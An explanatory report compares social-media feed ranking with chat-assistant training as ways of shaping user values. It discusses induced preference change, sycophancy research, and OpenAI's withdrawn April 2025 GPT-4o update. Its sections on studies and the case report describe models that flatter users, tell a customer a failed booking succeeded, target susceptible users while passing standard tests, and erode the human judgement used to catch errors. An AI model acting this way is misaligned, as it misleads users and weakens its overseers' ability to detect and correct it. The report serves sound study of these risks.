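# Conversational AI assistants as a channel for shaping user values

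## What assistants and feeds are trained for, and what counts as a change in values

Chat assistants are general-purpose conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, some for personal and moral questions as well as homework and code. Their developers train them partly on records of which answers people liked. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether assistants change what users believe and value, besides helping them get what they already want. The recommender systems that choose what appears in social media feeds raised a similar worry earlier, so feeds are the obvious comparison.

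*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone who has been offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay where they are. That person might spend the evening scrolling through a feed, or might ask an assistant what to weigh. Either could affect the decision, but the feed's content and the assistant's answer are produced in quite different ways.

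### How a feed ranks posts

A feed recommender selects existing posts and videos and orders them for each user, but does not write any itself. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces this process in X's published code. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The system then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

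The ranking itself comes down to a sum. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set it out, each post gets a score

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction (a reply, a repost, a like) and $w_k$ is the weight X gives that reaction. In the 2023 version a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The probabilities are forecasts. The weights aren't forecasts of anything; they are the company's decision about how much each reaction is worth.

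An example with invented numbers shows how much that decision can affect the ranking. Suppose our job-seeker has a 2% chance of replying to an angry post about people who move away for money, and a 5% chance of liking it. The post scores 0.27 for the reply plus 0.025 for the like, or about 0.30. A video of the new city's skyline, with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like, scores about 0.22 and ranks below it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight on a reply to 5.0. If the weight on likes stayed the same, the angry post now scores about 0.13 and the skyline video about 0.18, so they swap places even though neither the user nor the posts have changed.

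X's release shows the overall design of its system, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. Other platforms describe much the same design. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes as input up to 1,000 posts a member recently saw and what the member did about each. It predicts whether the member will linger on a new post, like it, comment on it or share it, and a weighted score sets the order, as on X. The engineers judged their latest model by time spent, which rose 2.10%, and by likes, comments and reshares, which rose 3.52%.

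Feeds no longer rely only on clicks and time spent. Meta's *Ranking and Content* explains that Facebook also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. In January 2026, Meta began using survey answers in Facebook's short-video feed too. Its announcement, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), lists higher engagement and retention among the benefits, which suggests that the surveys supplement the older goals rather than replace them.

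### How an assistant learns to answer

When a user asks about the job and the partner, an assistant writes new text about that particular job and partner.

Its training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it language and a great deal of knowledge, but not much of a disposition to answer questions helpfully. That comes from fine-tuning, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline. In the classic recipe, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and usually turns a pair of scores into a probability with the logistic formula familiar from chess ratings:

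$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. The developer can then generate many answers with the assistant, score them automatically, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human raters never see most of these answers, so the assistant is shaped by a model's estimate of what raters would have liked.

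Developers have since added a good deal to this recipe. They write specifications or "constitutions" that set out how the assistant should behave, and generate synthetic training examples from them. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore not the only influence on a current assistant. But Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work or worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, write that human feedback still plays a central role.

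The best-known fault this feedback can encourage is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. If our job-seeker reveals that they are eager to go, a sycophantic answer calls the move brave and skims over the partner's reasons. The job-seeker may well give that answer a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also note that most preference data capture short-term preferences. People judge an answer just after reading it, and nobody asks them a year later how the move turned out.

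Feeds and assistants both learn from a proxy for what is good for the user, but they tailor different things. A feed predicts how a particular user will react, but can only show that user what others have posted. A preference model typically combines many people's judgements into one standard, while the assistant adapts its replies to what the user has just typed. Researchers have also studied, in separate theoretical work, whether training on approval could reward a system for changing what its users want.

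### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Several different things could change in the person with the job offer, and studies of influence often measure only one of them.

Factual beliefs are the simplest case. The person may come to think that rents in the new city are a fifth higher, or that the partner would find work there within months. Such beliefs are true or false, and an assistant that corrects a false one helps the user.

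An attitude is a like or dislike of a particular thing. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) notes that the thing can be as concrete as a mosquito or as broad as capitalism, and that attitudes differ in strength and in whether the holder sees them as a moral issue. The person might come to like the offer, or stop liking the new city.

Most of the research discussed here draws on a theory of values developed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and apply across situations, and that each person ranks by importance. Few people are against either success or looking after those they love, but people differ over which should give way when the two conflict. A change in values is therefore nearly always a change in their relative importance.

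The weight a person gives to a value can shift on two very different timescales. Value priorities are the weights a person gives to different values in one particular judgement. After half an hour of talking about a job offer's salary and seniority, a person may put advancement ahead of their relationship, and may have changed back by morning. The value hierarchy is the lasting order behind such judgements. If career came to rank above closeness in general, the change would also affect the person's decisions about ageing parents and old friends.

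A change in attitude does not by itself show that a person's values have changed. Someone who learns that rents are higher may want the job less while their values stay the same. Attacking a value can also change attitudes related to it. Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which attacking the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly did. One proposed explanation is that people rarely have to defend their values, so they have few defences ready.

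Sharma and colleagues treat a person's actions separately from their beliefs and value judgements, because an assistant can act on someone's behalf in a way that doesn't express what they care about. For example, the job-seeker might be short of time, ask the assistant to write a message to the partner, and send it unread. This could change the relationship without changing the job-seeker's values.

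### Measuring values

Schwartz's theory names ten basic values and places them on a circle. Neighbours on the circle share a motive, and opposites pull against each other. The ten fall into four higher-order groups:

- **Openness to change:** self-direction and stimulation.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power.
- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence, which is care for people close to one, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature.

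Hedonism sits on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. According to Hanel and colleagues, researchers have replicated this structure in more than 80 countries. Experiments also support the circle. When researchers strengthen one value, its neighbours tend to rise and its opposites to fall.

A second line divides the circle into a personal half and a social half. Openness to change and self-enhancement focus on one's own interests and how one expresses them, while conservation and self-transcendence focus on one's relations with others. The job offer involves both halves, with pay and rank on the personal side and the partner on the social side.

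Researchers commonly measure people's values with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The revised version, which splits the ten values into nineteen narrower ones, has 57 short portraits of imaginary people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In a shorter version, reproduced in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), a portrait for achievement begins "Being very successful is important to her".

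Raw ratings mislead because some people give high marks to everything. Someone who answers 5 throughout and someone who answers 3 throughout both show no particular priorities. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Rahman and colleagues explain that the adjusted group scores then sum to roughly zero, so a rise in one lowers the others. A shift towards personal focus could mean that ambition grew or that concern for others shrank, and only the raw ratings can help tell which. The questionnaire also relies on self-reports. In 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the whole chain from values through attitudes to behaviour using actual behaviour instead of self-reports.

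A person's lasting hierarchy of values normally changes over years. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels, covering 18 and 26 years, and found that values go on changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-enhancement loses weight with age, while self-transcendence and conservation gain it. Measured values also shift noticeably over shorter spans. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites average correlations between repeated measurements of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise in the questionnaires, since few people overhaul their values in six weeks. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*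 (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found that more important values tended to be more stable over two years among 2,875 Australian adults.

Priorities at a given moment are easier to shift. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change reported values, with small to medium effects, and one 30-minute exercise whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. Unlike an ordinary chat about a job offer, those exercises deliberately targeted values, for example by asking people to analyse their reasons for holding them.

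### What "more deeply" can mean

One channel could act more deeply than another in three senses: its effect could be larger, last longer, or reach values and not only attitudes. A channel can be deeper in one sense but not in another. For example, a run of glossy videos might make the job-seeker very enthusiastic about the new city for a weekend, while a conversation with an assistant might slightly shift the balance between career and partner, and that shift might remain when the next offer arrives. A lasting change in the value hierarchy would be the most serious result and the hardest to demonstrate, because distinguishing it from ordinary drift takes months or years of measurement.

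Three statistical terms come up often in this research. A standardised effect, written d or SD, is the size of a change divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores, so that studies with different scales can be compared. If scores on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 and one group ends up 0.4 points higher than another, d is 0.5, and the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the other group. A control group goes through the same study without the thing being tested, which shows how much people's scores would have changed anyway. Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to search through nineteen values afterwards and report only the one that happened to change.

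## The theory that training on approval rewards changing the user

Whether a user approves of a reply depends on both the reply and the user. If an assistant can influence its users, training on approval can therefore succeed either by making it better at giving them what they want or by shifting their wants toward what it already offers. When a system meant to serve a person's wants alters them, researchers call this induced preference change.

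Training on approval can reward changing the user even if nobody at the company intends it and the assistant has no plan to do it. Training makes whatever earned approval more likely, and a thumbs-up doesn't record what produced it. Not every such change is harmful. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation, and people often go to a teacher or a therapist because they want to change what they want. The worry is about changes that raise approval without giving the person any reason to welcome them.

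### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can answer candidly or with flattery, and its users are either mild or entrenched in their views. The invented numbers below are the chances that each kind of user approves of each kind of reply.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mild user | 75% | 70% |
| Entrenched user | 50% | 95% |

Suppose also that each flattering reply has a 20% chance of making a mild user entrenched for good.

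If training credits a reply only with the approval it gets in that conversation, candour wins with mild users, 75% to 70%. Now let training credit the assistant with approvals over ten conversations with the same person. Ten candid replies earn 7.5 approvals on average. With constant flattery, the chance that the user is still mild after $t$ replies is $0.8^t$, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{9}\left(0.95 - 0.25 \times 0.8^t\right) \approx 8.4$$

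Flattering replies earn less approval than candid ones in the first conversation, the same amount in the second, and more from the third onwards. Their total approval overtakes that of candid replies in the fourth conversation. By the end, about 89% of users are entrenched, and training has favoured the replies that entrenched them.

Crediting only one conversation doesn't remove the problem entirely. If a share $e$ of users is already entrenched and the assistant can't tell who they are, flattery earns $0.70 + 0.25e$ per conversation and candour earns $0.75 - 0.25e$. The two are equal at $e = 0.10$. Short-sighted training would never create the first entrenched users, but once something else has entrenched more than 10% of users, it favours flattery for everybody and starts to entrench the rest.

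The result depends heavily on the invented 20% chance of entrenchment per reply. At 5%, flattery and candour would almost tie over ten conversations. If entrenchment wore off overnight, the gain from flattery would be much smaller.

### Early models of feeds

Much of the early formal work concerned recommenders. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a feed scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The feed can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learning method does not respond to it. Training on single conversations hides the incentive to entrench users with mild views in this sense, because it never credits later approvals to the reply that led to them.

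A hidden incentive can resurface even if nobody changes the goal. Krueger and colleagues had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raised the score in the current round, while cooperating raised it in the next one. A program that learns only from the current round should defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, many of the programs cooperated, though each still learned only from the current round. One likely reason is that copies that happened to cooperate raised their own later scores, so the outer loop kept them.

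The same outer loop had a similar effect in a toy news service, where showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic. The recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The researchers had built in the drift, so the experiment tested only how far training would exploit it. They also tried rotating the learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This largely removed the effect in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news service.

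Companies run something like this outer loop when they test several versions of a product on users for weeks and keep the one with the best retention. Each version may have been trained only on immediate reactions, but choosing between them by retention can still reward slow effects on users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-run training on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and it drifted towards tastes that were convenient to hold given what the feed showed. In parts of the circle users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that looked only a step ahead. When the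 researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had started with, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Both had pushed users towards the same region of the circle, but the long-run one had pushed much more strongly.

The researchers also trained a long-run recommender with two extra terms in its goal. One rewarded it for matching users' original tastes, and the other for matching the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. This version scored 6.21 by the original tastes, but its engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unrestricted version, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The simulation can't establish that any real feed behaves this way, since the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting tastes increased engagement.

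A recommender can also narrow its users' tastes without having a long-run goal. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe a loop in which a recommender shows popular items more often, which makes them more popular still, and then learns from the resulting clicks. People tend to like what they see often, so their tastes converge and become easier to predict. An observer then can't tell whether the system is performing very well or has changed its users so that it appears to.

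### Whose approval should count

When preferences change along the way, "do what the user wants" no longer picks out a single goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out the consequences. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action $a$ taken in a situation $s$. They replace it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. A designer must then decide which state of mind judges each action. Three of the options, over $H$ steps, are

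$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

which use the person as they were at the start, as they are at each moment, and as they end up. In the worked example, if the chance of approval measures how good a reply is, the three options give different answers for a user who starts out mild.

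| Who judges the ten replies | All candid | All flattering |
|---|---|---|
| The user as they were at the start | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| The user as they are at each moment | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| The user as they end up | 7.5 | 9.2 |

Recommenders trained on long-run engagement come closest to the middle row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard training on human preferences to the bottom row, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They say this training may instead be closer to a short-sighted goal that credits one step at a time.

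Judging everything by the user's starting preferences has its own flaw, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A user who arrives already entrenched would value ten flattering replies at 9.5 and ten candid ones at 5.0, so a system using this standard would keep flattering them even after they had begun to have second thoughts. Serving the starting preferences can also change them. One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that helps him achieve this ambition turns him into someone who rejects it.

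A longer horizon, meaning more steps that training credits, can encourage or discourage changing the user. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so the total reward becomes positive at the third step. They prove a more general result for simple cases where the user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than the best available without the change, a long enough horizon always favours making it. A short horizon favours clickbait because it wins the next click, but a longer one can discourage it because it gradually loses the user's trust.

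They compare eight possible goals and find fault with each. Some still reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing. One of their own proposals permits only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, which for Bob leaves only inaction. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders also learn how users would like their preferences to develop. That would help with someone who wants to become more patient, for example, though a system could presumably influence those wishes too.

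### What raters reward

The worked example assumes that people sometimes approve of flattering answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared for Anthropic, used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and fitted a model to predict which answer the raters preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points.

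The team then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had made the test hard by choosing the false answers from thousands of drafts.

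Training against such scores produced less clear-cut results. Some kinds of sycophancy grew, others shrank, and some were present before this stage of training began. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* therefore supports the view that human feedback contributes to sycophancy, but not that it is the only cause.

Those models are long out of date, and newer work has complicated the explanation. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded answers in three datasets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a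 dataset built from raters in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

When users made unsound claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to a thumbs-up button, because the people voting are the ones who asked. The contrast counts against the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can remove the bias towards agreement. That bias seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating and what they think their job is.

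Training can still turn a small bias in the data into a large one in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out to trace how biased comparisons affect the learned reward and then the assistant's behaviour, which earlier studies had mostly left unexplained. Roughly, if a model's agreeing answers tend to score higher than its other answers, training makes agreement more common. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score. In the usual mathematical treatment, training multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If half of a model's answers agree with the user and raters prefer those 56% of the time, the logistic formula for preference models gives them a score advantage of about 0.24. With $\beta = 1$ the share of agreeing answers rises only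 to 56%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches about 92%. A weak preference for agreement in the data therefore doesn't determine how sycophantic the finished assistant will be, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the comparisons they graded.

The researchers trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters, as developers now often do. The judge followed written criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these criteria directly rewarded agreement, such as the one for supportiveness, which gave credit for validating the user's views. Inappropriate agreement appeared in 39.9% of test answers when the criteria favoured a quality and in 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to show this effect. Among randomly chosen qualities, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered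 it.

### Training on simulated users

All of these comparisons come from raters judging answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns from its users' own ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. They had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process.

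Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harm in all four test settings. It encouraged users who wanted to hear that their drug use or violence was fine. It agreed strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told the customer the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.

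In a further experiment, only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave bad advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The 10% threshold in the worked example holds only if the assistant can't tell its users apart. If it can, it can learn to flatter some of them even when only a small minority reward flattery.

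The safeguards the researchers tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, most of whom never changed. The model found and exploited weaknesses that the researchers had written into these users. Only the setting about trying something harmful matched the structure of the theory, in which a reply changes what happens to the user and so raises later ratings, and training in that setting covered just two exchanges. When the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. The experiment is good evidence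 that training on approval can lead a model to find and exploit susceptible users, but only weak evidence that it would lead a model to make users susceptible.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering, so the evidence for the general concern no longer comes only from simulations.

### Could dialogue go deeper than a feed?

Feeds and assistants both learn from signs of approval, so the theory applies to both. The argument that assistants have more power to change people rests on their ability to write. A feed can only choose among existing posts, and there may be no post that addresses one person's doubts about leaving a partner behind for a job. An assistant can write that text, and try a different argument if the person objects. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a modelling study from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero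 (2026) call the risk from personal assistants qualitatively different because assistants generate information and put it in context.

People also tell an assistant things that a feed would have to infer from their clicks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users and found that the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% with users who seemed open to it.

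Memory adds to this. In the same tests, putting a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else changed little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and the average fell to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Recommenders also draw on long records of what each person has seen, so assistants differ from feeds mainly in what they can do with memory.

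Privacy and trust may matter more than memory. People often comment to disagree with a bad argument in a feed, but only the user reads an assistant's reply. A person who asks for advice has also, to some extent, agreed in advance to be influenced by the answer, which few people do when they scroll through short videos.

There are also good reasons to doubt that assistants influence users more than feeds do. Users choose when to talk to an assistant and what to talk about, and many conversations don't involve values. A feed can return to a subject every day without being asked. Even if one conversation had more influence than one post, the feed might have more influence over a year.

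Feeds also currently seem to have a stronger incentive than assistants to change users. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that platforms were increasingly training recommenders for long-run engagement, including at YouTube and Meta. Standard assistant training compares single answers, so raters can't reward an effect that takes ten conversations to appear. This protects users only partly, since short-sighted training can still favour flattery, and a company that chooses between versions of an assistant based on user retention can reward longer-term effects.

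Paid raters offer some protection that users don't. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Providers also train against flattery directly, with some success. Among the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to nearly 48% when the models had no user profile. All of these assistants learned partly from approval, so the wide range suggests that developers' other choices matter a great deal.

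The most interesting doubt is about the direction of the effect. A sycophantic assistant agrees with what the user already thinks, so it may hold values in place instead of moving them. Tomašev and colleagues build this into their model. The assistant keeps an estimate of the user's values, which moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. Its influence pulls the user a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards that estimate. Experience pulls the user a fraction $w$ of the way towards whatever values suit their changing circumstances. If circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$, and the user's friends drift at the same rate, the equations imply that the user trails behind by

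$$\text{gap} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, $\alpha$ is zero and the gap is $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is three times as wide. The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the two can remain close to each other while both stop matching the world. The study calls this a trust trap. These results all depend on the assumption that the assistant has such a pull, which the study doesn't measure.

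Keeping someone's values from changing can count as influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence by comparison with how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. People's values normally keep changing in adulthood, so an assistant that kept a 25-year-old's priorities fixed for ten years would have influenced them a great deal by this definition. A questionnaire given at the beginning and end would show no change. Only a comparison with similar people who hadn't used the assistant could detect the influence.

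### When approval no longer reveals the error

Most faults in a product annoy people and lower its ratings, but flattery can eventually raise them. In the worked example, a company that moved mild users from candid replies to flattering ones would see approval drop from 75% to 70% in the first conversation, then climb to about 92% by the tenth. The company would probably conclude that the update was a success and that people had needed a little time to get used to it, even though all ten replies were worse, by the standards those users started with, than the candid ones they replaced.

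Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't help, because they would now judge by the altered standard. Retraining on their latest preferences would build the change into the next version. The theory bears on long-run risk as well as flattery because developers rely on human judgement both to notice when an AI system has gone wrong and to train it to correct the problem. If the system shifts that judgement, its errors can grow while its ratings improve. The altered preferences could include how much people want to leave to AI. Someone who has gradually come to want an assistant to make their decisions would approve when it made more of them.

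New users could still expose the fault in the example. If a company showed both kinds of reply to mild users who had never used the flattering version, it would find that they preferred candour, 75% to 70%. But it would have to deliberately keep such a group separate, and as more people use assistants, it becomes harder to find anyone whose standards an assistant hasn't already influenced.

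## The over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a case report

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. On 29 April OpenAI published a short account of what had gone wrong, and on 2 May it published a longer one explaining how user ratings had been used in training, so the theory can be compared with what happened in a real product.

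### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected a fairly subtle change and told users little about it. Over the weekend, people began posting screenshots of the new version's replies. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when a user presented a joke business plan to sell "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called it genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

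People choose which screenshots to post, and some of these users were testing the model. VentureBeat describes one who pretended to have paranoid delusions. The examples show what the update could produce, but not how often it did. OpenAI said that besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025), citing posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

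Some users had noticed the flattery before the update. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) describes about ten days of growing complaints, which rose steeply after the update. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The update seems to have made an existing tendency much worse.

### How thumbs-up data tipped the balance

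OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight to give each signal, much as X does with replies and likes.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

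Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still cause a problem together. Suppose a model starts out writing candid and flattering replies equally often, and the combined reward signals score candid replies 2 points higher. Under the formula used earlier for the effect of training, with $\beta = 1$, flattery falls to about 12% of replies. Suppose also that each of three changes cuts the candid replies' lead by 0.8 points. One change alone leaves them 1.2 points ahead, and flattery rises only to 23%. With all three, flattering replies lead by 0.4 points and make up about 60%.

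OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hedged most of it with "may" and "likely". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery went away, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using them in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Still, Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the account to a good engineering post-mortem. The company also had little reason to invent a fault in its own training.

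The mechanism matches the short-sighted version of the theory. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and some users already liked being agreed with, as the votes on Chatbot Arena also suggest. The model could therefore get those ratings without changing anyone. The case is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's explanation did not include the other half of the theory, that such training rewards making users easier to please.

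No one measured whether the update changed what users believed or valued. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. If it had also asked users of both versions about their opinions or priorities, it could have tested influence directly, though the test was perhaps too small and brief to detect a slight effect. The evidence on how flattery affects people comes from separate experiments.

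### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check in place before launch, and each missed the problem for a different reason.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Research on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

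The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model's answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A model that encourages an ordinary user's bad idea doesn't fit well into either category of testing.

OpenAI has expert testers spend time talking to each new model, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". These testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

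The A/B test seemed to show that people liked the new version. It was the least independent of the checks, because the thumbs ratings it counted were now also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good scores and apparently happy users. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

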